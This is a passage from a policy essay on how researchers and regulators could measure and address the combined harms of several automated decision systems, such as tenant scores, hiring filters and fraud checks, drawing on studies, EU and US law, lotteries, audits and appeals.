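Governments and companies often introduce a system in some places before others, which gives researchers a natural experiment. In the University of Kansas' *New report presented to EPA evaluates future of ‘cumulative impact assessment’* (2025), the economist David Slusky, who served on the National Academies committee, stresses the value of natural experiments and of linking administrative records.

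From 2007, Indiana moved welfare applications in about two thirds of its counties from local caseworkers to a remote, partly automated system run by IBM. In *Certification and Recertification in Welfare Programs* (2023), Derek Wu and Bruce Meyer compared counties using linked records on nearly three million recipients. One year after the change, enrolment had fallen by 15% for food assistance, 24% for cash assistance and 4% for Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes. Someone who relied on all three could lose several kinds of support because of one change.

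The study measures the effect of a package of changes that included call centres and less contact with caseworkers, so the software may have caused only part of the fall in Medicaid enrolment. Much of that fall lasted after Indiana abandoned IBM's system, which shows that removing a system may not undo its effects.

Comparing places that adopt a system at different times can mislead if its effects grow over time, a problem that Andrew Goodman-Bacon analysed in *Difference-in-differences with variation in treatment timing* (2021). Suppose a tenant score causes ten extra evictions in its first year, twenty in its second and thirty in its third. One city adopts it in year one and another in year three. In year three, evictions rise by ten in both cities, so a researcher who uses the first city as the comparison would conclude that the score had no effect in the second. Researchers can avoid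 this error by comparing adopters only with places that have not adopted yet.

### Simulating the city

In a simulation, researchers can turn off all three systems at once and count how many people keep their homes. Ray and colleagues simulated lending to distinguish fairness at one firm from fairness across the whole system of lenders, policymakers and other institutions.

A simulation's results depend on its assumptions, and the important one here is how harms combine. In *The silent accumulation*, Šucha (2026) distinguishes harms that add up, harms that amplify one another, and harms that have almost no effect until they reach a threshold. Suppose one bad result lowers a renter's chance of keeping her home by one percentage point. If five such results add up, they lower it by five points. If each does twice as much harm as the one before, they lower it by 31 points (1 + 2 + 4 + 8 + 16).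 Data on people with a single bad result fit both models equally well, so choosing between them requires data on people who have had several.

### A total can be easier to detect than its parts

Small effects are hard to distinguish from chance. A common rule of thumb for the number of people a study needs in each of two groups is:

n ≈ 16 p(1 − p) / δ²

Here p is the average rate of the outcome across the two groups, and δ is the difference between their rates. A study of this size has about an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual level of statistical significance.

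In the invented city, the hiring platform alone raised the share of renters who lose their home from 3% to 3.25%. A study would need about 77,500 renters in each group to detect that increase, but the city has only 20,000. The three systems together raised the share to 4.5%, which a study could detect with about 2,600 renters in each group. The study would need more if it assigned whole neighbourhoods to groups instead of individuals, because neighbours tend to have similar lives.

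So three studies could each fail to find an effect even though the combined effect was large and easy to detect. Researchers can solve this statistical problem the same way as the problem with decisive systems, by comparing people affected by all of the systems with people affected by none, if they can find both groups.

### Indicators of power

The city's table measures harm to renters, so even perfect figures would not show claim (b), that power moves to particular actors. To show that, researchers would need indicators of the degree, scope and concentration of an actor's power, and each indicator could give a false alarm.

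The vendor of the tenant score could measure its power over applicants by applying a more lenient threshold to a random sample of them. If 10% of the sample still had no flat after three months, compared with 25% of the other applicants, the vendor's choice of threshold would change the share without a flat by 15 percentage points. This measure resembles performative power, but it includes changes in people's prospects as well as their behaviour.

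A crude version of this test would give a false positive for a weather service. A storm warning may keep half the city at home, but people would stop listening if the service kept issuing false ones. The indicator should therefore count only changes that the actor could sustain.

A simple indicator of scope is the number of areas of a person's life, such as work, housing and health, in which the actor can change the result. This count would wrongly include a cloud company whose computers run all three of the city's systems but which has no say in whom they reject, so researchers should count an area only if the company can change decisions there. They should separately record its ability to cut off the service, which is also a form of power. *The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026) lists kinds of power that a count of areas might miss: economic, epistemic, narrative,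 authoritative and physical.

To measure concentration, researchers could count the people over whom the same actor has at least a given degree of power. They could test a vendor's power by changing its default setting and counting how many decisions change. This is a better test than market share or the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, because a vendor could serve every employer in the city while each one wrote its own criteria.

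Claim (b) also involves a shift in power, so researchers need to measure each indicator at two dates. Otherwise, they might mistake authority Michigan's unemployment agency had long held for power it gained from MiDAS.

Another approach is to measure how much power ordinary people have. Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, designed such a measure as a goal for AI systems to pursue. Leaving out some details, a person's power is:

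I = log₂ Σ C²

C is Ruth's chance of achieving a particular goal, reduced if she would have to wait for it, and the sum covers all the goals she might have. If she could be sure of getting whichever of four flats she wanted, her power would be log₂ 4, or 2. If she had only a 50% chance with each, it would be log₂ 1, or 0, the same as if she could be sure of just one flat. The measure for a whole population gives extra weight to the people with the least power.

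This measure could be a good indicator for claim (a), though estimating everyone's chances would be a huge task. It can give the wrong result for claim (b). If one vendor replaced forty landlords' separate tenant scores with a single, more generous score, tenants would have more options, so the measure would rise even though power had become more concentrated.

### What stands in the way

Many systems have no unaffected group to use for comparison. About a third of Indiana's counties kept the old welfare process, but no similar group of American cities has gone without search engines. Researchers can instead compare people with heavy and light exposure, which tells them about the effect of small changes in exposure but less about the total effect. They can also study what happens when someone bans or switches off a system, though Indiana's case shows that people may not return to their earlier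 circumstances.

The data are often secret, and no single organisation has all of them. A landlord knows which applicants it refused, but not which of them lost a job. Cities may not know which systems are in use. Amsterdam now requires anyone who collects data with devices in public spaces to report them, and Christofi suggests that cities also publish the impact assessments of individual projects. A register would help a researcher list the stressors, but it would not show how they affected people.

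Linking the records could also create the power that researchers want to measure. A government could use a database of every resident's job applications, benefits and rent to choose whom to pursue. A statistics office could reduce this risk by removing names, letting researchers work only on its own computers, and releasing only totals. People would still have to trust the office, and the law would have to stop other agencies from using the linked file.

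Systems also change while researchers study them. Halfway through a three-year study, a vendor may retrain its model or a landlord may change the threshold. The results then describe a mixture of systems, some of which no longer exist. Dated records of each change would let researchers separate the versions, and Šucha proposes giving auditors access to such logs.

Finally, other things change at the same time. If rents rise by 20% in the year the tenant score is introduced, more people will lose their homes even without the score. Comparing with other cities corrects for this only if rents there rose by a similar amount. Landlords in cities with rapidly rising rents may also be the first to adopt a tenant score, because they have more applicants to sort.

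### Proposals for AI

Christofi wants local authorities to assess a city's whole digital strategy, with the municipality in charge, other public bodies supplying data and residents taking part. In Belgium, researchers have taken groups of people on "walkshops", walking past sensors and cameras and talking about how these affect them. Christofi also cites Alessandro Mantelero and Samantha Esposito, who argue that the assessors of large smart city projects should have no ties to the organisations behind them.

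Šucha applies the environmental idea to AI more widely and would add three tasks to audits of individual systems. Developers would list the other AI systems their users already deal with, predict effects over time, and check whether their own system might push people past a harmful threshold. Šucha also proposes measuring a person's exposure by its frequency, duration, intensity and variety, and by the person's age at the time.

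Šucha's framework is theoretical and mainly concerns attention, emotions and decision-making. Its measure of exposure suits apps that people use every day. Ruth, however, may never see her tenant score, and a single false entry could harm her more than hours with a recommendation feed. Researchers would need to measure the effect on her by counting decisions and their consequences.

The proposals also differ on who should do the measuring. A developer knows its own system well, but it can't see most of the others and has a reason to find no problem. A municipality can ask other agencies for records and can start from its residents, so Christofi's arrangement seems better for hiring, benefits and housing. But a municipality may have little access to a global platform's data.

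One strength of Šucha's plan is that it could produce evidence against its own hypothesis. In the first three years, researchers would test whether people's total exposure explains differences between them that age, income and similar factors do not. If it doesn't, Šucha accepts that the case for strict governance would be weaker.

### What can researchers measure?

| Effect | Can researchers measure it? |
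|---|---|
| How often one vendor's filters reject the same people | Now, if the vendor cooperates |
| How a system changes access when some places adopt it first | Now |
| How a change in ranking affects clicks over a short period | Now |
| How often employers, landlords, banks and agencies all turn down the same people | With linked records |
| How many decisions a vendor could change through its default settings | With access to vendors' and customers' records |
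| How much several systems together reduce people's income or housing | With linked records and places that differ in which systems they use |
| How a system changed politics if everyone began using it at about the same time | Perhaps not |
| Whether many small harms make a global catastrophe more likely | Perhaps not |

Some political effects leave no record. If people decide not to hold a protest because they expect cameras, there is no crowd to count. Researchers could survey people about this, but those who fear surveillance may not answer honestly.

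A global catastrophe is even harder to study, because researchers can't compare how often catastrophes happen in worlds with and without these systems. But they could measure some of the steps that might lead to one. For example, a hospital could switch off its triage tool for a day, with extra staff on hand, to find out whether its nurses can still sort patients safely.

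## What do current laws examine, and what would change the outcome?

A regulator that had measured the combined effect of several AI systems would still need a law that allowed it to act. Most of the relevant laws apply to one system, employer, platform or market at a time, so a harm spread across several of them can occur without anyone breaking the law.

### One system at a time

Suppose Ruth lives in the European Union. The AI Act places its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems, which it lists by purpose. The table shows whether each of the five systems she dealt with is on that list.

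| System | High-risk under the AI Act? |
|---|---|
| Résumé filter | Yes |
| Hospital triage tool | Yes, for emergency care |
| Tenant score | Only if it counts as a credit assessment |
| Bank's fraud check | No, the credit category leaves out fraud detection |
| Search ranking | No |

The provider of a high-risk system must identify and reduce that system's risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, but nobody has to assess Ruth's five systems together. Providers must also monitor their systems after selling them and, where relevant, analyse how they interact with other AI systems. That analysis might cover a tenant score that uses a credit score, but not five unconnected systems that all count against the same person.

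The Act also exempts a listed system if it poses no significant risk, for example because it has little influence on the final decision. Many small influences can add up, so this test could miss some of them. But the exemption does not apply to systems that profile people, as most résumé filters do. The European Commission has published draft guidelines on which systems count as high-risk, according to Paul, Weiss' *Next stop on the digital omnibus*.

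The duties for high-risk systems do not apply yet. National Law Review reports that an amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 moved the start date for stand-alone systems, such as hiring and credit tools, from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The duties for AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices, now start on 2 August 2028.

### One platform at a time

The Digital Services Act covers Ruth's search ranking if the search engine has at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. A company that runs a service this large must assess the "systemic risks" of its own service every year, including risks to elections, and take steps to reduce them.

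Suppose four platforms each move a different 0.2% of voters towards the same party. Each company could call its own effect small, and none has the data to calculate the total of 0.8%. EU regulators can consider combined effects in their yearly report on the main risks across all large platforms, but each company has to reduce only the risks from its own service.

The law also sets no clear limit on acceptable risk. The first fine under the act, €120 million against X in December 2025, was for a misleading verification badge, a poor database of adverts and obstructing researchers, all of which are easier to prove than damage to public debate.

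### One employer or tool at a time

Under Title VII of the US Civil Rights Act, applicants can challenge an employer's selection method if it disadvantages a racial group or one sex, even unintentionally. Lawyers call this disparate impact. The employer can respond that its business needs the method. People with employment gaps are not a protected group, so the law may not help them even if every employer's filter rejects them.

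Federal enforcement has also weakened. In April 2025, President Trump told agencies to give low priority to disparate-impact cases. According to *AI Hiring Lawsuits Shaping Employment Law* (Mills, 2026), a federal memo in June 2026 argued that enforcing such claims contradicts Title VII. Applicants can still sue, and *Mobley v. Workday* is testing whether they can sue a vendor as well as an employer.

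New York City's Local Law 144 regulates automated hiring tools, and the New York City Public Advocate's *Artificially Inevitable* (2026) calls it the first law of its kind in the United States. Employers must have an independent auditor check these tools for racial and gender bias every year and must publish a summary of the results. Under the city's rules, a tool is covered only if the employer relies on it alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. An employer that gave five tools equal weight might therefore not have to audit any of them.

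Auditors may pool data from several employers that use the same tool, but pooled figures can hide large gaps for particular positions, as the pymetrics data showed. The law also does not require auditors to count the people a tool rejected at every employer they applied to.

A 2024 study of 391 employers found published audits from only 18, although some of the others may not have used a covered tool. In December 2025, the state comptroller reported that the city department responsible for the law had found one violation among 32 companies, while state auditors found at least 17 possible violations at the same companies. In *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), WilmerHale expects the department to enforce more aggressively in general, helped by more money and staff.

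### One market at a time

Courts have more experience of combined effects in competition law. In 1991, the EU's highest court considered a German publican's contract to buy beer from one brewery and ruled that judges should look at all similar contracts in the market together. If those contracts shut out other brewers, an individual contract breaks competition law only if it contributes significantly to shutting them out. Under guidance from 2014, a supplier with no more than 5% of the market usually does not contribute significantly.

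A vendor of hiring filters that bound employers to exclusive contracts could come under this rule. But the court would ask whether rival vendors could sell their filters, not whether applicants could find work.

Merger law can also consider a series of deals together. The EU treats deals within two years as one, but only if they are between the same parties, so a vendor could buy a different small rival every year without triggering the rule. American guidelines from 2023 let regulators examine the whole series.

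### Should the law protect society as well as individuals?

In *Beyond the individual*, Smuha (2021) argues that laws centred on individual rights miss some of the harm AI does. If police use a biased facial recognition system, the people it misidentifies suffer individual harm. Together, these harms are a collective harm to people of colour. Smuha also identifies a societal harm, because even people the system never scans have an interest in living in a society that treats its members equally.

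Individuals may not be able to protect that interest in court. They may not know that a system affected them, or may find the harm too small to be worth a lawsuit. They may also have agreed to the system in exchange for a service, without thinking about its effects on others.

Smuha proposes remedies for AI modeled on EU environmental law. That law requires public assessments of major projects, funds an agency that monitors the environment, and gives people rights to information and participation, as well as wider access to the courts. It therefore does not rely only on people whom pollution has injured. Smuha's proposals for AI include a right to challenge public decisions without proving personal harm.

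Smuha criticised the 2021 draft of the AI Act for judging each system in isolation and for giving the public no right to complain to regulators. The final version lets anyone who suspects a breach complain. It also requires many public bodies to assess a high-risk system's effect on fundamental rights before using it, but they still assess each system separately.

A societal harm can occur without a shift of power. For example, officials who cannot explain a tool's decisions may weaken the rule of law even if nobody gains control. Smuha's remedies could expose both societal harms and shifts of power, but supporting claim (b), that power moves to particular actors, would still require evidence about who gained it.

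*Collective Societal Risks* (2026), by Sweden's National Board of Trade, makes a similar argument about recommendation systems and chatbots that influence what people read, believe and buy. Each design choice may be lawful and each effect minor, but millions of people experience these effects repeatedly. No EU authority has a clear mandate to manage the long-term result. The board recommends using existing laws more fully, especially the Digital Services Act, and does not propose a new one.

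### The case against regulating diffuse harms

Kommerskollegium concedes that this kind of harm is difficult to define, prove and attribute, and that regulating it raises concerns about free expression and innovation. Critics can object more broadly that companies can obey a rule only if they know what it forbids. If forty landlords each use a lawful tenant score, none has broken a rule, and none can tell whether their own score will push the city past some limit. A court may be unable to separate the effect of the scores from that of rising rents. A regulator with a vague power to prevent societal harm could choose its targets, which would itself concentrate power.

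This is a good reason not to fine a company for a total it did not control, but a weaker objection to rules that apply without proof of harm in each case. Drivers have to obey a speed limit even on an empty road, because lawmakers set the limit using evidence about traffic as a whole. A city could likewise ban tenant scores from counting disputes more than three years old. It would need evidence that such scores cause harm overall, but not proof of each landlord's share of that harm, and a breach would be easy to show.

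Researchers can sometimes measure very small effects. Kommerskollegium cites an experiment on 61 million Facebook users during the 2010 American elections. A message encouraging people to vote led to an estimated 340,000 extra votes, equal to about 0.6% of the users. But this was a single message that the company could show to some users and not others. Measuring the effect of years of exposure to many systems is much harder, so the objection is stronger there.

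### Lotteries near the threshold

Jain, Creel and Wilson (2024), in *Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning Should Be Randomized*, propose using lotteries to interrupt repeated rejection, drawing on the philosopher John Broome's theory of fairness. Suppose two patients need the same kidney, and their chances of survival are 51% and 49%. Broome thinks that simply choosing the first would ignore the second patient's claim, so each should have a chance that reflects the strength of their claim. Brad Hooker objects that a lottery would be very unfair if the chances were 99% and 1%. Jain, Creel and Wilson therefore suggest accepting the strongest candidates directly and randomising only near the threshold.

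Suppose ten employers share a ranking of 1,000 applicants, and each interviews 250. If they all interview the top 250, the person in 260th place gets no interviews. Suppose each employer instead interviews the top 125 and draws the other 125 by lottery from the next 250 people. The person in 260th place then has about a 50% chance with each employer and, if each employer holds its own draw, only about a 0.1% chance of getting no interviews. The share of applicants with no interviews falls from 75% to about 62.5%. But the person in 400th place still gets none, so the lottery does not help people whom a shared error has pushed far down the list.

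Deciding borderline cases by lottery can reduce accuracy only slightly. Jain, Creel and Wilson used Swiss data to predict who would stay unemployed for at least a year and so should get help. When they chose the quarter of people with the highest predicted risk, they were right about 63% of the time. Using a lottery for people near the cutoff lowered this success rate by just 0.8%. In separate simulations with several decision-makers, randomization that lowered the success rate by 2% cut the share of people rejected by all of them by more than 20%.

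Targeting the lottery can reduce the loss further. The researchers trained 11 versions of each model on different data samples. They accepted everyone whom all 11 versions selected, and gave everyone else a chance that depended on how many versions selected them. For one type of model, the loss was 0.2%, compared with 0.6% when the same share of places was randomised near the threshold.

Research funders such as the British Academy and the Volkswagen Foundation already use lotteries to choose among proposals. These lotteries usually give every proposal above a minimum standard the same chance. *A Principled Approach to Randomized Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) points out that a clearly weaker proposal can then win while a better one loses. Lotteries also have thresholds that determine which proposals enter the draw. According to *Smooth Partial Lotteries for Stable Randomized Selection*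 (2026), a tiny change to one review can, in some existing designs, replace guaranteed acceptance with a lottery among all applicants.

Hedden and Raghavan question whether fairness requires a lottery when some candidates are better qualified, since perhaps the strongest claim should win. They add that a lottery is not always fairer than a certain outcome. If two people ought to have chances of 90% and 10%, giving the first a certain win is closer to that than tossing a coin. A correctly weighted lottery would avoid this problem, but someone would have to know the right weights.

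Lotteries also suit only some decisions. Jain, Creel and Wilson rule them out for criminal trials, because a court has to judge each defendant separately. The same reasoning seems to apply to benefits that every eligible person is entitled to.

In hiring, a lottery mainly spreads rejection more evenly. The vendor could still keep Ruth out everywhere by ranking her 400th. It would lose some power over people near the threshold, but only if someone else set the lottery's range.

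### Different suppliers for public agencies

Public agencies could directly reduce concentrated power by limiting how much they buy from one vendor. Suppose a benefits office uses five fraud checks and, like Ruth's bank, refuses anyone with three flags. If no vendor supplies more than two of the checks, no vendor can cause a refusal alone. EU procurement law already lets agencies divide a contract into lots and limit how many one supplier can win.

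It may do less to reduce shared errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* describes a simulated labour market in which somewhat more applicants got no interviews when every firm used one of the latest models than when firms chose models at random. If the errors of five fraud checks have a correlation of 0.7, the five are worth about 1.3 independent checks. An agency should therefore test competing systems on the same cases and see where their mistakes overlap.

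The agency would have to pay for several contracts and might get less accurate systems. Regions with different suppliers could also treat identical claims differently, which is harder to justify for benefits than for jobs.

### Audits that follow applicants

An employer cannot see whom its competitors' filters reject. *Algorithmic Pluralism*, by Jain and colleagues, therefore proposes that the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, the federal agency that enforces employment discrimination law, collect data on who is rejected across employers. If the agency found that filters kept rejecting carers, for example, employers could let applicants explain why they had stopped working.

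The pymetrics study shows that such an audit is possible when a vendor cooperates. Bommasani and colleagues recommend that policymakers create new ways for independent researchers to get access. A city that already requires audits could start cheaply by having them report the share of repeat applicants whom a tool rejected every time. Following people across vendors would cost more and put more private data at risk.

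An audit could show a regulator which vendors' settings affect the most people, and therefore where to act, though it would not itself get anyone a job or take power from a vendor. The commission is unlikely to start such audits soon, because in September 2025 it told staff to close cases based only on disparate impact.

### Limits on sharing flags

A rule against passing on unverified suspicions could stop one false flag from causing several refusals. The United States has had a rule of this kind since 1988. Before a federal agency cuts someone's benefits because of a computer match with other records, it generally has to verify the information independently and notify the person. The verification matters because notice alone did not protect people in Michigan who missed a questionnaire.

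Dutch campaigners won a stronger limit by challenging SyRI in court. This government system combined records from different public bodies to identify people who might be committing fraud. In 2020, a court in The Hague ruled that the law behind it violated the right to private life, partly because outsiders could not check how the system worked.

Such limits also protect some guilty people. If 900 of the 1,000 people on a shared fraud list are fraudsters, banning the list spares 100 innocent people but makes fraud easier for the other 900. Agencies could instead share the evidence without labelling anyone a fraudster, remove old entries and tell people they are on the list.

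Hiding information can also make decision-makers rely on worse clues, and bans on employer credit checks may have this effect. Amanda Agan and Sonja Starr sent about 15,000 fictitious job applications before and after New Jersey and New York City banned questions about criminal records on application forms. At employers affected by the bans, white applicants received 7% more callbacks than similar Black applicants before the bans and 43% more afterwards. The gap probably grew because some employers assumed that Black applicants had criminal records.

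For public agencies, though, keeping records apart has a further benefit, because it limits the scope of a government's power over each person.

### Appeals to a person

Appeals can correct errors that no system catches. EU data protection law generally gives people the right to ask for human review of important decisions made entirely by software. In 2023, the EU's highest court ruled that a credit agency's score can itself count as such a decision if lenders rely heavily on it. A person can therefore have rights against the company that produces a score as well as the bank that uses it.

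If an agency receives 10,000 appeals a year and each takes two hours to review, it needs about 12 full-time staff. With only six, it would fall behind by 5,000 cases a year. Smuha warns that when the backlog is large, officials may treat careful review as just a cause of delay and accept what the software suggests.

The outcome also depends on what a person can appeal. If all five of the bank's systems flag Ruth and she has to challenge each flag separately, she must win three appeals to get an account. With a right to challenge the bank's final decision, she needs to win only one. Neither right would help her with a search ranking that loses her clients without her noticing.

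Appeals mostly help individuals and leave the overall pattern of decisions in place. They reduce an organisation's power only if the reviewer is independent, as a court or ombudsman is. A bank that reviews its own decisions only moves them from its software to its staff.

### Bargaining over data

Vincent and colleagues want journalists, researchers and other people who produce information to bargain collectively with AI companies. Copying information costs almost nothing, so competition pushes its price towards zero, and companies that can collect and process a lot of it capture much of its value. A developer that can easily do without one journalist's articles might still need the work of thousands, so an organisation that represented them could demand payment, regular reports or limits on how the developer uses the material.

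Competitors who negotiate prices together can break antitrust law, so governments would have to clarify or change the rules. Vincent and colleagues have not tested their proposal, but some evidence from news publishers suggests that bargaining works only if the company needs what the other side can withhold. After Canada passed a law in 2023 to make large platforms pay for news, Google agreed to pay C$100 million a year, but Meta blocked news on Facebook and Instagram.

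Ruth would have little to withhold, since her tenant score comes from court records and former landlords. If she refused a check, the letting agent could choose another applicant.

Collective bargaining, unlike a lottery, aims to give people their own power against large companies. It could also protect those companies from competition if smaller developers could not afford the payments. The bargaining organisation would also gain power over its members, so they would need to be able to replace its leaders or leave.
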